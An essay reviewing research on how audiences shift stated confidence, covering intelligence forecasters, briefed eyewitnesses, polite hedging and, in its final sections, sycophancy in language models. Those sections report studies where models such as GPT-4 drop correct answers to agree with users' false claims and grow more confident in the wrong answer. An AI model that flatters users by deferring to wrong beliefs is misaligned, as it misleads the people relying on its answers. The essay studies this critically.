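- Mandel and Tetlock note that intelligence training warns against overconfidence and hardly mentions the opposite error, which may teach people to lower every estimate.
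- Managers and colleagues helped to shape the forecasts. If several people have different evidence for the same conclusion, the combined case is stronger than any one person's, but a compromise between their estimates will not reflect that.
- The scale had no value between 90% and 100%. An analyst who was 96% sure and wrote 90% would look underconfident for lack of a better option.

Easy questions are a less convincing explanation for the analysts' underconfidence. Mandel points out that people who are nearly always right have little room for overconfidence, but that would not explain why the harder forecasts were more cautious. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covers 2,013 scorable forecasts and again reports underconfidence, with no sign that easy topics accounted for the analysts' skill. Self-protection alone doesn't explain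 the underconfidence well either, because analysts who only wanted to avoid blame would have given forecasts near 50%, and few forecasts fell between 40% and 60%.

Other analysts who answer to governments have sometimes been overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) cites two studies. In one, American estimates about nuclear proliferation were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. In the other, American analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. Friedman also surveyed 1,894 military and civilian security officials, most of them at military colleges in North America and Europe. When they called a statement 90% likely to be true, it was true only 58% of the time.

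These officials were answering a survey and expected private feedback on their biases, whereas the Canadian analysts were writing for managers who would question them. The contrast fits the idea that having to defend a forecast makes people more careful. But the officials answered quickly and from intuition, while the analysts had time to research subjects they knew well and colleagues to check their work. A fairer test would have the same analysts forecast the same events twice, once in a report they had to defend and once in private.

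## Eyewitnesses preparing for cross-examination

The forecasters in the tournament knew before their first scored forecast how the researchers would judge them. Eyewitnesses usually pick someone out of a lineup first and only later prepare for a lawyer's questions about it. By then their choice is on record, and they know the lawyer wants to discredit it. In Tetlock's model, people in this position turn to defensive bolstering.

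### The staged theft

For *The tractability of eyewitness confidence and its implications for triers of fact* (1981), Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay staged a theft in front of 80 people who did not know it was an experiment. They then showed the witnesses a set of photographs, which included the thief in some cases but not in others. Some witnesses picked the thief and others picked an innocent person. Half of each group met a "prosecutor", who suggested that they rehearse answers to questions they might face under cross-examination.

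Cutler and Penrod (1995) describe this briefing in more detail in *Mistaken identification*. Briefed witnesses were warned that the defence lawyer would probably be hostile, look for inconsistencies and press them on details. Both briefed and unbriefed witnesses were then cross-examined and, at the end, asked how confident they were. The researchers showed 38 of these cross-examinations to 152 mock jurors, who watched in groups of four.

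| Witnesses | Number | Confidence (seven-point scale) | Jurors who believed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the thief, not briefed | 10 | 5.25 | 40% |
| Picked the thief, briefed | 10 | 5.33 | 45% |
| Picked an innocent person, not briefed | 9 | 3.83 | 44% |
| Picked an innocent person, briefed | 9 | 6.08 | 73% |

Unbriefed witnesses who were right were clearly more confident than those who were wrong. This useful difference disappeared among briefed witnesses, because the mistaken ones were much more confident than mistaken witnesses who had not been briefed. They were even more confident than the accurate briefed witnesses, but with nine or ten people in each group, that could easily be chance.

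Cutler and Penrod suggest that the accurate witnesses were already so confident that their ratings had little room to rise. That can't be the whole explanation, since the mistaken witnesses reached 6.08 on the same scale. Perhaps the accurate witnesses had fewer doubts to overcome.

Jurors could not tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones even when the witnesses had not been briefed, and briefing made their judgments worse. If a court heard equal numbers of accurate and mistaken witnesses, then at the rates in the table, 48% of the unbriefed witnesses whom jurors believed would be right, compared with 38% of the briefed ones. The effect of briefing on belief narrowly missed statistical significance, but jurors were significantly more likely to vote guilty when the witness had been briefed. They suspected that more than a third of the witnesses had been coached, but their suspicions were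 unrelated to which witnesses actually had been.

The unbriefed witnesses also faced cross-examination, so the experiment tests the effect of preparation, not the effect of having an audience. Hostile questions may have lowered the confidence of the unprepared witnesses who were wrong to 3.83 from a higher starting point. If so, part of the difference arose because the briefing prevented a loss of confidence, not because it increased confidence. A rating taken before the briefing would help to separate these two effects.

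Preparation does seem to protect witnesses in this way. In *Hypnotic Interrogation, Pretrial Preparation, and Witness Testimony During Direct and Cross-examination*, Spanos, Quigley and colleagues (1991) showed people a video of a shooting. Those who identified a mugshot were later questioned in a mock courtroom, and the ones who had been prepared for trial were much less likely to disown their identification under cross-examination. But this preparation was meant to build confidence, whereas the prosecutor in 1981 mainly gave warnings and suggested rehearsing.

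A later experiment by Lindsay, Wells and O'Connor, which Cutler and Penrod also describe, used a real courtroom in Kingston, Ontario. A practising lawyer spent 15 to 25 minutes preparing each witness. Mock jurors voted to convict in 68% of cases when the witness had identified the right person and in 70% when the witness had not. Because every witness was prepared, the experiment couldn't measure the effect of preparation. The result does make it less likely that the earlier jurors failed to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones only because the setting was artificial.

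### How a witness can become surer without new evidence

Wells and colleagues concluded that "The witnesses seem to convince themselves of their accuracy", and a briefing could lead them to do so in at least two ways.

Rehearsal makes an account more fluent, and people may mistake that fluency for truth. Cutler and Penrod cite a 1978 experiment in which witnesses grew more confident about the details they reported as researchers questioned them repeatedly, though a later study found otherwise. Vividness can also mislead people. *Does the Experience of Remembering Differentially Influence the Factual Accuracy of Recognition* reports two studies in which the experience of remembering, including how vivid it was, affected people's confidence more than their accuracy.

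A witness who expects to be pressed on details also has a motive to look for supporting reasons. Someone who picked a man with a heavy jaw from a photo lineup may decide that the thief had a heavy jaw too, without noticing that this detail comes from the photograph. Such reasons add no evidence, because the witness could have found reasons for choosing any other face and rehearsed them just as fluently. The participants who explained their toxicity estimates for invented bugs became less sure instead, but they faced no hostile questioner.

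A witness who only wants to appear credible may have private doubts but still say "six out of seven" because hesitation looks bad. The witnesses in 1981 gave their ratings during the cross-examination, so the higher numbers could reflect real conviction, an attempt to appear credible or both.

The briefing hardly changed the accurate witnesses' ratings, although they had just as much reason to look credible and could rehearse too. This counts somewhat against either performance or fluency from rehearsal as the whole explanation. A search for reasons fits a little better, if people with more doubts search harder. Asking witnesses to rate their certainty privately after the briefing would be a much better test.

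Witnesses can also become more confident because of what they hear from others. *Eyewitness confidence* describes an experiment with 70 thefts, each staged in front of a pair of witnesses. The researchers separated each pair, showed them photographs that did not include the thief, and gave biased instructions that led 96% of the witnesses to pick someone anyway. The researchers then told most witnesses what their partner had supposedly done.

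According to Cutler and Penrod, witnesses who heard nothing about their partner rated their confidence at 6.90 on average on a ten-point scale. Those who believed the partner had picked the same person averaged 8.77, and those who believed the partner had said the thief wasn't there averaged 3.57. Unlike a briefing, a second witness's choice can be real evidence, so some change was reasonable. But witnesses who were then told the partner had withdrawn the matching identification still averaged 8.53.

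### Confidence in private and in front of others

In *Public Eyewitness Confidence Can Be Influenced by the Presence of Other Witnesses*, Shaw, Appio and colleagues (2007) asked the same people for some ratings in private and others in public. In the first two experiments, students came in groups of three or four. Each student studied a booklet of 16 faces for 30 seconds, then saw a series of faces and said whether each had been in the booklet. They gave half of their answers anonymously and the other half aloud to the group, who acted as jurors and rated their memory. The jurors had studied different booklets, so they could not catch a mistake.

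In the third experiment, one student was the only witness and two others were the jurors. In the fourth, students playing detectives watched slides of a missing woman's apartment, then answered multiple-choice questions about objects in it. Some students were the only detective. Others knew that fellow detectives would answer the same questions in front of the same judge and might contradict them.

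| Situation | Private confidence | Public confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Several witnesses, different faces (Experiment 1) | 6.24 | 6.67 |
| Several witnesses, different faces (Experiment 2) | 6.36 | 7.07 |
| One witness, faces (Experiment 3) | 6.28 | 6.25 |
| One witness, apartment (Experiment 4) | 56.6% | 58.0% |
| Several witnesses, same apartment (Experiment 4) | 62.0% | 52.0% |

The first three experiments used a scale from 0 to 10. The audience raised confidence in the first two. It lowered confidence among the detectives who could be contradicted, but did not significantly change it among people who were the only witness. The audience did not change accuracy in any experiment.

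Shaw and colleagues believe that witnesses use confidence to compare well with other witnesses. On this view, witnesses claim more certainty when nobody can prove them wrong and less when somebody might, because being sure and wrong is more embarrassing than being unsure and right. Two earlier studies by Shaw's group also found that when all the participants had seen the same thing, they expressed less confidence in public but were just as accurate.

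The explanation is plausible, but it rests on experiments that also differed in other ways. Confidence rose in a task about faces and fell in one about an apartment, and no experiment varied only the risk of contradiction. Detectives in groups were also more confident in private than lone detectives (62.0% compared with 56.6%), although both answered the private questions under the same conditions. If that difference was partly chance, the ten-point drop in public overstates the effect.

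These results also don't show what happens when people learn of an audience after giving an answer. The students knew before answering that they would share their answers, whereas the witnesses in 1981 had already identified someone when they learned of their audience. The third experiment comes closest to accountability in the narrow sense, because the witness gave a short reason for each choice. But witnesses also wrote down reasons in the private condition, so the experiment tests the effect of facing the jurors rather than the effect of having to explain.

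People's confidence ratings seem to be more useful when they must explain the ratings themselves. Shaw and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Kassin, Rigby and Castillo in which some participants were told they would have to explain their confidence ratings to the experimenter. Their confidence tracked their accuracy better than that of participants who weren't told this.

*Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* compared witnesses who first described an event to a person with witnesses who first described it to a chatbot. Those who spoke to a person were more confident at first, but their confidence had dropped by a later interview, while the chatbot group's confidence stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that rapport with the interviewer raised confidence, though they call this speculative.

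The mock jurors in Shaw's experiments relied heavily on witnesses' confidence. In the three experiments with faces, their ratings of a witness's memory correlated strongly with the witness's stated confidence (0.72 to 0.82) but not significantly with accuracy. Real jurors can make the same mistake. Cutler and Penrod describe the case of Shaun Deckinga, a Minnesota carpenter whom a jury convicted of two bank robberies in 1993. Jurors said they had convicted him because the bank tellers seemed so sure, but another man later confessed.

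### Recording confidence at the first identification

The remedy is to ask witnesses how sure they are as soon as they identify someone, and to record their answer before they learn whether they picked the suspect or start preparing for court. Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that identifications made with low confidence at this point are prone to error, while those made with high confidence are usually accurate if the police ran the lineup properly.

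The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* (2017) calls lineup conditions "pristine" when the suspect doesn't stand out from the other people in the lineup, the officer running it doesn't know who the suspect is, and the officer warns the witness that the culprit may not be there.

In older research, Cutler and Penrod reported an average correlation of only 0.25 between accuracy and confidence stated just after a lineup decision, and advised against using confidence to judge an identification. But a weak correlation is compatible with high accuracy among the most confident witnesses. Suppose 100 witnesses pick someone from a lineup. Thirty say they are certain, and 27 of them are right. The other 70 are less sure, and 40 of them are right. The correlation is only about 0.32, yet 90% of the certain witnesses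 are right.

Now suppose that preparing for trial makes 20 of the less confident, mistaken witnesses certain. Fifty witnesses would then tell the court they are certain, but only 54% of them would be right. With a record of what they said at the lineup, the court could identify the 20 who became certain only later.

The wording of an early statement can also be revealing. Gronlund and Benjamin (2018) describe the case of Ronald Cotton, who received a sentence of life in prison plus 54 years, largely because the victim had identified him. At a live lineup, the victim had said, "This looks the most like him." The victim was comparing the people in the lineup, one of whom would look most like the culprit even if the culprit were absent. The victim had also picked Cotton once before, so he may have looked familiar. DNA testing cleared him after he had spent more than ten years in prison.

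A confident witness can be wrong even when their statement was properly recorded. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* tested children and adults who saw the events for different lengths of time, and found that high confidence did not predict accuracy. The researchers note that people may not allow for poor viewing conditions when they judge their own memory. An early record also can't correct for a biased lineup. Low confidence, meanwhile, does not prove that a witness picked the wrong person.

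The statement at the lineup is not entirely private either, since the witness makes it to an officer. Shaw's results suggest that witnesses may already adjust it if they know that others saw the same crime.

Courts can also warn jurors about the limits of eyewitness evidence, as New Jersey does in its official instructions. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, showed 335 mock jurors a 35-minute murder trial with either a strong or a weak identification. The odds of a guilty vote were about two and a half times as high with a standard instruction as with New Jersey's. But New Jersey's instruction did not make jurors better at telling the strong identification from the weak one.

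## Hedging to spare a listener or defer to a superior

The eyewitnesses gave their confidence as a number, but in conversation people mostly put it into words, and the same word can serve several purposes. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 70% chance of a complication and tells the patient that one is "possible". The doctor may be reporting the odds honestly but vaguely. The word also softens bad news and protects the doctor from blame if the complication doesn't occur.

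The patient has to guess which purpose the doctor had. One patient takes the word as a plain report and puts the chance at 55%, while another assumes the doctor is being kind and puts it at 74%. Both figures are averages from an experiment described below. The second patient is nearly right here, but the same guess would be 24 points too high if the doctor had meant 50% and was speaking plainly. Neither patient can work out the doctor's purpose from the dictionary meaning of the word. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, reports that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%.

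### When people should soften their words

The usual explanation is the politeness theory of Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who built on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", a person's public self-image. Clelland (2022) explains in *Understanding how Pragmatic Factors influence Ambiguity in the Production and Comprehension of Health Information* that people want others to think well of them and also want to act without interference. Bad news and criticism threaten the first wish, while orders and requests threaten the second. Speakers who can't avoid such a threat soften it by hedging, apologising or hinting.

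Brown and Levinson expressed the weight of a threat as a sum:

*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

*D* is the social distance between speaker and listener, *P* is the listener's power over the speaker, and *R* is the size of the imposition or, for bad news, its severity. Because the three are added together, grave news for a close friend may need as much softening as a small complaint to a chief executive. *Face Management and Negative Strengthening* gives the example that telling someone their publication list is not rich is more threatening when a student intern says it to a head of department than when the head says it to the intern.

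Clelland finds the evidence for power stronger than the evidence for distance. People with little authority over a listener softened their attempts at persuasion more, and well-established Wikipedia editors are less polite to other users. Studies of distance have mixed results, and one found less politeness between people who were further apart. But much of this research measured the politeness of requests, which needn't involve a probability. It supports the idea that people defer to superiors but doesn't show how much deference changes a reported estimate.

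People can also defer to a superior without using hedges. Clelland retells the story of a co-pilot who thought there was too much ice on the wings to fly safely but, instead of telling the captain so, asked, "you see how much ice is on the wings back there?" The plane crashed shortly after trying to take off. The question was far weaker than the co-pilot's actual opinion, even though it contained no hedge such as "possibly" or "I think".

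### What speakers choose to say

A simple way to separate wording from belief is to give everyone the same estimate. In *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, Sirota and Juanchich (2015) asked 132 Americans to imagine that they saw a 50% chance that a friend's used car would break down, or that a friend's shares would lose value. Participants chose one of seven phrases to tell the friend, ranging from "a very small probability" through "evenly probable" to "quite probable", and then gave their reason. In 110 of the 264 answers, the reason was either tact or caution in case they were wrong.

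The table combines the two situations and leaves out 18 answers with other reasons.

| Reason given | Answers | Phrase below 50% | "Evenly probable" | Phrase above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convey the probability | 136 | 10% | 56% | 35% |
| To be tactful | 69 | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| To be cautious | 41 | 44% | 20% | 37% |

Tactful and cautious speakers understated the risk about four times as often as plain speakers did. Caution could also lead people to overstate it, since a speaker may fear blame for missing a breakdown as much as for predicting one that never happens.

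Participants later translated each phrase into a percentage. By their own translations, plain speakers had conveyed about 57% on average, and tactful speakers about 7 points less. Fewer than a third of the tactful speakers had chosen the phrase that meant 50%, which was the probability they had in mind. Their average was still almost exactly 50% because their understatements and overstatements cancelled out.

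Participants gave their reasons only after choosing a phrase, so some who noticed that they had understated the risk may have explained it afterwards as tact. An earlier study, *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?* (Juanchich and Sirota, 2013), avoided this problem by telling people which aim to have. Those told to soften the news or avoid blame generally chose phrases expressing lower probabilities than those told to be informative, although they may just have been doing what they thought the instructions demanded.

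In the last of these experiments, 182 people estimated the chance that burglars would break into a house left empty for some weeks in their own city, and the chance that a buyer could find a good used car there for under $500. People told to be tactful gave a lower chance of burglary but a higher chance of finding the car than people told to speak plainly. So tact moves people towards what the listener hopes to hear, which doesn't always mean sounding less sure.

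People who must pick from a list of probability phrases can be tactful only through the phrase they choose, so studies that use such lists may exaggerate how often people hedge out of tact. In 2016 Holtgraves and Perdew published two experiments on this kind of hedging. In the first, which Clelland describes, participants told someone that their car might need either a new battery or, much worse, a new transmission. Whether the chance was 20%, 50% or 80%, their words conveyed a lower probability for the transmission than for the battery.

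*Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news* (Clelland and Haigh, 2023) describes Holtgraves and Perdew's second experiment, in which participants explained in their own words that a friend was failing at university because of too much drinking and partying. Some addressed the friend and others a third person, and they were 20%, 50% or 80% certain of the explanation. They used so few hedges that Holtgraves and Perdew scored indirectness instead. One indirect answer was "Well I'd be failing too if I partied that often". Indirectness depended about as much on whether participants were addressing the friend as on how certain they were (effect sizes of 0.32 and 0.34).

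Clelland and Haigh suspected that a formal setting would make people hedge again. They asked 200 people without medical jobs to play a specialist and write a letter about a serious diagnosis, such as multiple sclerosis. About half the letters were addressed to the patient and the rest to the patient's family doctor, and the instructions described the diagnosis as either certain or uncertain.

Uncertain writers used 5.58 hedges per letter and certain ones 2.97. The addressee made no significant difference to hedging. Letters to patients contained slightly more hedges, but they were about a quarter longer, which alone could explain the difference. The addressee did affect expressions such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", which averaged 1.24 in letters to patients and 0.43 in letters to doctors. Comparing patients with doctors may understate the effect of politeness, because a specialist has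 more authority over a patient than over another doctor. In Brown and Levinson's sum, the higher severity for the patient increases the politeness expected, while the patient's lower power reduces it.

Another free-writing study did find more hedging towards the person affected. *Ageing and communication in face-threatening contexts* (Long, MacPherson and Rubio-Fernandez, 2021) asked 100 adults to pass on 20 pieces of bad news. In one scenario, they feared after a meeting that a co-worker would lose their job, and either that co-worker or someone from another department asked how it had gone. Participants expressed uncertainty more often to the person affected, though only younger adults showed this difference. When they chose from a list, they also gave that person a lower probability of the bad outcome.

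The event was the same for both listeners, so the co-worker's job was equally safe in both versions. A second experiment, with 100 new participants, found more uncertainty about a job loss than about a pay cut. That result is harder to interpret because people may think pay cuts are more common. Long and colleagues recorded only whether a message contained any uncertainty, while Clelland and Haigh counted every hedge in a long letter. An informal reply to a colleague also leaves less room for apologies and explanations. Either difference could explain why one study found an effect of the listener and the other didn't.

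### What listeners infer

Listeners face the opposite problem of inferring the speaker's estimate from the word. For *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked 810 French adults to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and "possibly" from deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each percentage from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, and said whether the doctor was unsure or was breaking the news tactfully. The table gives the average of the best-matching percentages.

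| Condition | Thought the doctor was unsure | Thought the doctor was tactful | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 57% (669 people) | 71% (141 people) | 59% |
| Deafness | 55% (324 people) | 74% (486 people) | 67% |

On average, people took the same word to mean a 59% chance of insomnia and a 67% chance of deafness. Nearly all of the gap arose because more people thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness (60%) than about insomnia (17%). If only 17% had thought so in the deafness case, the average estimate there would have been about 58%. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure in both cases gave nearly identical estimates, 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

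Participants chose their own interpretation, so cause and effect could be reversed. Someone who already feared that deafness was likely might have concluded that the doctor was softening the news. The researchers also removed 131 people who considered insomnia worse than deafness. That makes sense for testing their theory, but the averages therefore don't describe everyone who might hear such news.

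In Clelland and Haigh's study, where the wording of the letters also varied, a further 200 people each read one letter and estimated the chance that the patient had the disease. Their estimates didn't depend on whether the letter was for the patient or the doctor, so the extra apologies had not obscured the message. The estimates averaged 70% when the writer was certain and only slightly lower, 63%, when the writer was not. Readers rated letters with more hedges as more polite and the diagnosis in them as less probable. These readers were outsiders, though, and a patient might look harder for bad news in the same letter.

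Speakers and listeners also disagree about motives. The speakers in Sirota and Juanchich's 2015 study mostly said they wanted to inform, whereas listeners in earlier research mostly thought speakers were protecting themselves. The speakers in that earlier research were experts, whom people may expect to guard their reputations, so speakers and listeners might agree more about a friend's advice. Speakers may also describe their own motives too favorably.

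Stating a probability as a number doesn't entirely remove the ambiguity, because listeners may still take it as a polite understatement. In *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?*, Sirota and Juanchich found that people who assumed a speaker was being polite or cautious adjusted the number upwards.

### Why counting hedges does not measure belief

These findings matter for accountability research because an audience can change people's wording without changing their estimate. The speakers in the 2015 study all had 50% in mind, but a researcher who saw only their phrases would have concluded that some thought a breakdown unlikely and others likely. Writers may also choose a vague phrase to protect themselves, as in the intelligence reports that no outcome could contradict.

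Hedges carry some information about what the writer believes. In Clelland and Haigh's letters, the writer's certainty affected hedging far more than the addressee did. But even writers who were certain of the diagnosis hedged about three times per letter, though some of those hedges may have been about symptoms or treatment. A letter with four hedges could easily have come from a writer who was certain of the diagnosis or from one who wasn't.

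Researchers could measure an audience's effect by asking speakers to state their confidence privately, as a percentage, before and after telling them who will hear their message, and then collecting the message. They would also have to score hints as expressions of doubt, or they would count a co-pilot who only hints at a problem as a confident speaker.

### Models playing subordinates

Language models learn from text that people wrote for bosses, patients and friends, so they may pick up the hedges without the reasons for them. Ulmer and colleagues argue that models have no social motives but that developers train them to match what users prefer. On this view, whether a model writes "possibly" may depend on the kind of text or conversation it is continuing as well as on how likely its answer is to be right.

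Ulmer and colleagues draw part of their evidence from counts of expressions in different kinds of text. The figure 100% is especially common in news articles, which often quote people who are absolutely certain, while 50% is more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. Words of certainty and doubt that were frequent in these texts also tended to be frequent in models' answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. This is weak evidence of copying, because the researchers don't know whether the models had trained on those texts, and the correlations could reflect ordinary English, in which "might" is more common than "conceivably".

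They also put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which newer models have since replaced. They gave each model a role, such as an employee who wants to impress a boss, a suspect trying to ease an interrogator's suspicion or a citizen addressing a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models expressed their certainty in words or in numbers, but not both, or didn't express it at all. In strict hierarchies such as citizen and monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both forms. How well their words and percentages matched their accuracy varied greatly between roles, although the questions were the same.

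The imagined listener clearly changes how models talk about certainty, but not necessarily by making them hedge more. Ulmer and colleagues counted words such as "certain" as well as "maybe", so they would also have counted a model telling the monarch it was 100% sure. The instructions also supplied some of the motives, and a model that plays a nervous employee on request may not defer to a real user who is a manager. Sirota and Juanchich fixed their speakers' estimates at 50%, but Ulmer and colleagues didn't hold the models' internal confidence fixed, so we can't tell from their results whether only the wording changed.

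A hedge is harder to interpret when this motive is missing. The patient who took the doctor's "possible" as kindness had reason to raise the estimate from 55% to 74%, because doctors do sometimes soften bad news. If a chatbot uses the word mainly because it is common in medical writing, the same correction could make the patient's estimate less accurate.

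## Language models told what the user believes before they answer

Ulmer and colleagues gave models an audience by assigning them a role, such as a citizen addressing a monarch. Ordinary users also give models an audience, without trying to. A user who writes "I believe the answer is B" before asking a question tells the model what its reader thinks. Users may also mention that they are doctors or beginners, or sound angry, pleased or frightened.

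A model that reads the user's opinion before answering is in a similar position to Tetlock's students who expected to meet a liberal or a conservative. It can agree instead of working out its own answer. However, nobody has told the model that it will have to justify its answer, so it has a known audience but no accountability in the narrow sense. The user's opinion may also be evidence, since a user who believes the answer is B may well be right, whereas a discussion partner's conservatism gives a student little evidence about whether the death penalty is fair.

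### When a user's opinion is evidence

Suppose a model gives option A a 70% chance of being correct and options B, C and D 10% each. The user then says the answer is B. How much the model should change these probabilities depends on how often users like this one are right. The table assumes that users who are wrong are equally likely to pick any of the wrong options.

| Such users are right | A | B | C and D together |
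|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time (guessing) | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 60% of the time | 52% | 33% | 15% |
| 90% of the time | 19% | 75% | 6% |

A model that becomes less sure of answer A because a fairly well-informed user prefers B is behaving sensibly, and if the user is an expert, it should switch to B. Experimenters usually make every suggestion wrong without telling the model, so a model that gives weight to the views of people who are often right will lose some accuracy. A shift that doesn't depend on how reliable the user is would be a better sign of sycophancy than a loss of accuracy.

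### Agreeing with users who are wrong

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models that are small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters each. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. When the user claimed to believe a randomly chosen wrong option, the models picked that option 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

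In other prompts, users described themselves as anything from a novice to a leading authority. Wang and colleagues write that this changed agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model, although their detailed results include a gap of 7.2 points for the model Pythia. Six of the seven models agreed slightly less with self-described experts than with beginners, whereas a model that weighs evidence would agree more with experts.

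Three of the models, Falcon, OPT and Pythia, seem to have been largely unable to answer the questions. When they rejected the user's answer, they chose the correct one of the three remaining options about a third of the time, as they would by guessing, so the user's opinion can't have overridden much knowledge. The other four chose correctly roughly 70% to 80% of the time in those cases, so their results are better evidence of whether a user's opinion can override knowledge.

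Wang and colleagues also attributed the same kind of wrong belief to somebody else, writing "they believe" instead of "I believe". They report that this lowered agreement by an average of 13.6 points, though the drop is about 16 points in their detailed results. The table shows how often the four better-informed models agreed.

| Model | User, beginner | User, expert | Someone else, beginner | Someone else, expert |
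|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 40% | 23% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 46% | 24% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 62% | 40% | 45% |
| OLMoE | 78% | 78% | 51% | 61% |

When the opinion belonged to someone else, all four models gave more weight to an expert than to a beginner, as they should if they treat opinions as evidence. When it belonged to the user, the models agreed with it more often, and the user's expertise made almost no difference. This is some of the clearest evidence that models respond to the user as an audience and not only as a source of information. The models were small, though, and they may also respond to "I believe" because of how such sentences usually continue in ordinary text.

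### Where the user's opinion takes over

Wang and colleagues examined the internal processing of Llama and Qwen models to find when they begin to favor the user's answer. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which revises an internal representation, and then converts the last layer's output into a prediction of the next word. Researchers can use a technique called the logit lens to apply that conversion to an earlier layer, which shows the answer the model would produce if it stopped there.

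In Llama, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer was clearly ahead in the first ten layers. Between about layers 16 and 19, the correct answer pulled ahead if the prompt contained only the question. If the prompt also contained the user's opinion, the user's answer pulled ahead, and the correct one never built up a strong lead. So the model doesn't appear to compute the correct answer first and then replace it with the user's at the last moment.

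To test whether the internal representation affected the answer, the researchers ran the model with and without the user's opinion and copied the representation from one run into the other. Copying from the run without the opinion reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36 points. Copying in the other direction raised agreement to 47%, about the usual rate for this model when a user states an opinion. But the researchers copied the representation at layer 32, Llama's last. By then the model has practically chosen its answer, so copying the representation is close to copying the answer. The experiment confirms that the last layer controls the output but gives little evidence of how the opinion got there.

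Prompts from beginners and experts produced nearly the same representation in that last layer, so the researchers conclude that expertise has no effect because models don't represent it. This is hard to reconcile with the third-person results, where expertise did matter. A model could easily encode in an earlier layer that the user is a professor, but not use that information when choosing a letter.

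### Confidence moves to the wrong answer

Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), in *PARROT*, measured confidence as well as answers. They asked 22 models 1,302 MMLU questions twice, once plainly and once with a false claim from a supposed expert. A medical question, for example, ended with someone claiming to be an experienced physician and saying that a wrong option was correct.

The researchers estimated internal confidence from the probabilities each model assigned to the letters A to D. They report changes on a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of −0.51 means a probability fell by 51 percentage points. The table lists some of the models with confidence figures.

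| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, false claim | Chose the claimed answer | Change for correct answer | Change for claimed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44% | 4% | 94% | −33 points | +65 points |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 18% | 80% | −51 points | +69 points |
| DeepSeek-chat | 81% | 50% | 44% | −17 points | +31 points |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 71% | 16% | −5 points | +6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 76% | 10% | −1 point | +2 points |

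OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) abandoned 698 of its 939 correct answers for the false one the user claimed was right. It also gave higher confidence to the false answers it accepted (about 95%) than to its own correct ones (87%). Trust in experts can hardly justify this, because a model that starts with 87% confidence in one option, and the rest spread evenly over the others, would have to treat such users as right more than 99% of the time to reach 95% confidence in another.

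The newest models in the study behaved very differently. GPT-5 chose the claimed answer on only 47 of 1,302 questions, and on 35 of these it had given the same wrong answer before anyone suggested it. It switched to the user's answer on the other 12, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 92% to 93%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 89% to 83%, but Celebi and colleagues have no confidence data for it. Newer models have since replaced both, so GPT-4's collapse is a poor guide to how current models respond when a user bluntly states a wrong answer to an exam question.

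The confidence changes are also hard to compare between models because the researchers flattened some models' probabilities much more than others' to correct for overconfidence. If a model goes from being 98% sure of one of two options to being 98% sure of the other, this counts as a change of 96 points with the mildest setting in the study and 37 with the strongest. Some models with small measured changes may therefore have shifted more than it appears, although the broad difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 is also present in their answers.

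Internal confidence in this experiment is the probability that the model will *write* a given letter after reading the prompt, so it is not equivalent to the private notes in Tetlock's experiments. If a model internally represented A as correct but was about to write B to match the user's belief, its probabilities would still favour B. They measure how firmly the model will agree with the user, but not whether its underlying assessment of the answer has changed.

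### Users who say how sure they are

Real users often hedge their suggestions. In an early study of this, *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) varied whether the user's suggestion was right and how sure the user claimed to be (20%, 80% or unstated). They used 3,900 factual questions and 800 unfinished conversations, such as negotiations, whose outcome the model had to predict.

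Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by 7 to 20 points on the factual questions, depending on the model, and by 21 to 45 points on the conversations. Correct suggestions raised it by similar or larger amounts. When users said they were only 20% sure of a wrong suggestion, accuracy on the conversations still fell by 17 to 48 points. Taken literally, someone who is 20% sure that a negotiation will end in a deal thinks it probably won't, so a model that treated the number as evidence should have leaned towards the opposite answer. The models may have taken "20% sure" loosely to mean "unsure", as people might, but even then they should have deferred less to the user.

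The researchers also checked how well they could predict from a model's confidence whether its answer was right. They converted both the confidence it stated and the probability it gave its answer into estimates of accuracy. The Brier scores of these estimates mostly improved when the model was given suggestions. When every suggestion about a conversation was wrong, they improved by 0.07 to 0.10.

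The scores probably improved mainly because the model's accuracy became more predictable, not because the model got better at judging its own answers. If a model is right half the time and its confidence carries no information, the best estimate is 50% for every answer, which scores 0.25. If wrong suggestions cut its accuracy to 20%, estimating 20% every time improves the score to 0.16. The researchers refitted their conversion whenever they changed the share of correct suggestions, so it could adjust to the new accuracy. Improvements were large when the suggestions were all right or all wrong and small when they were mixed, which fits this explanation.

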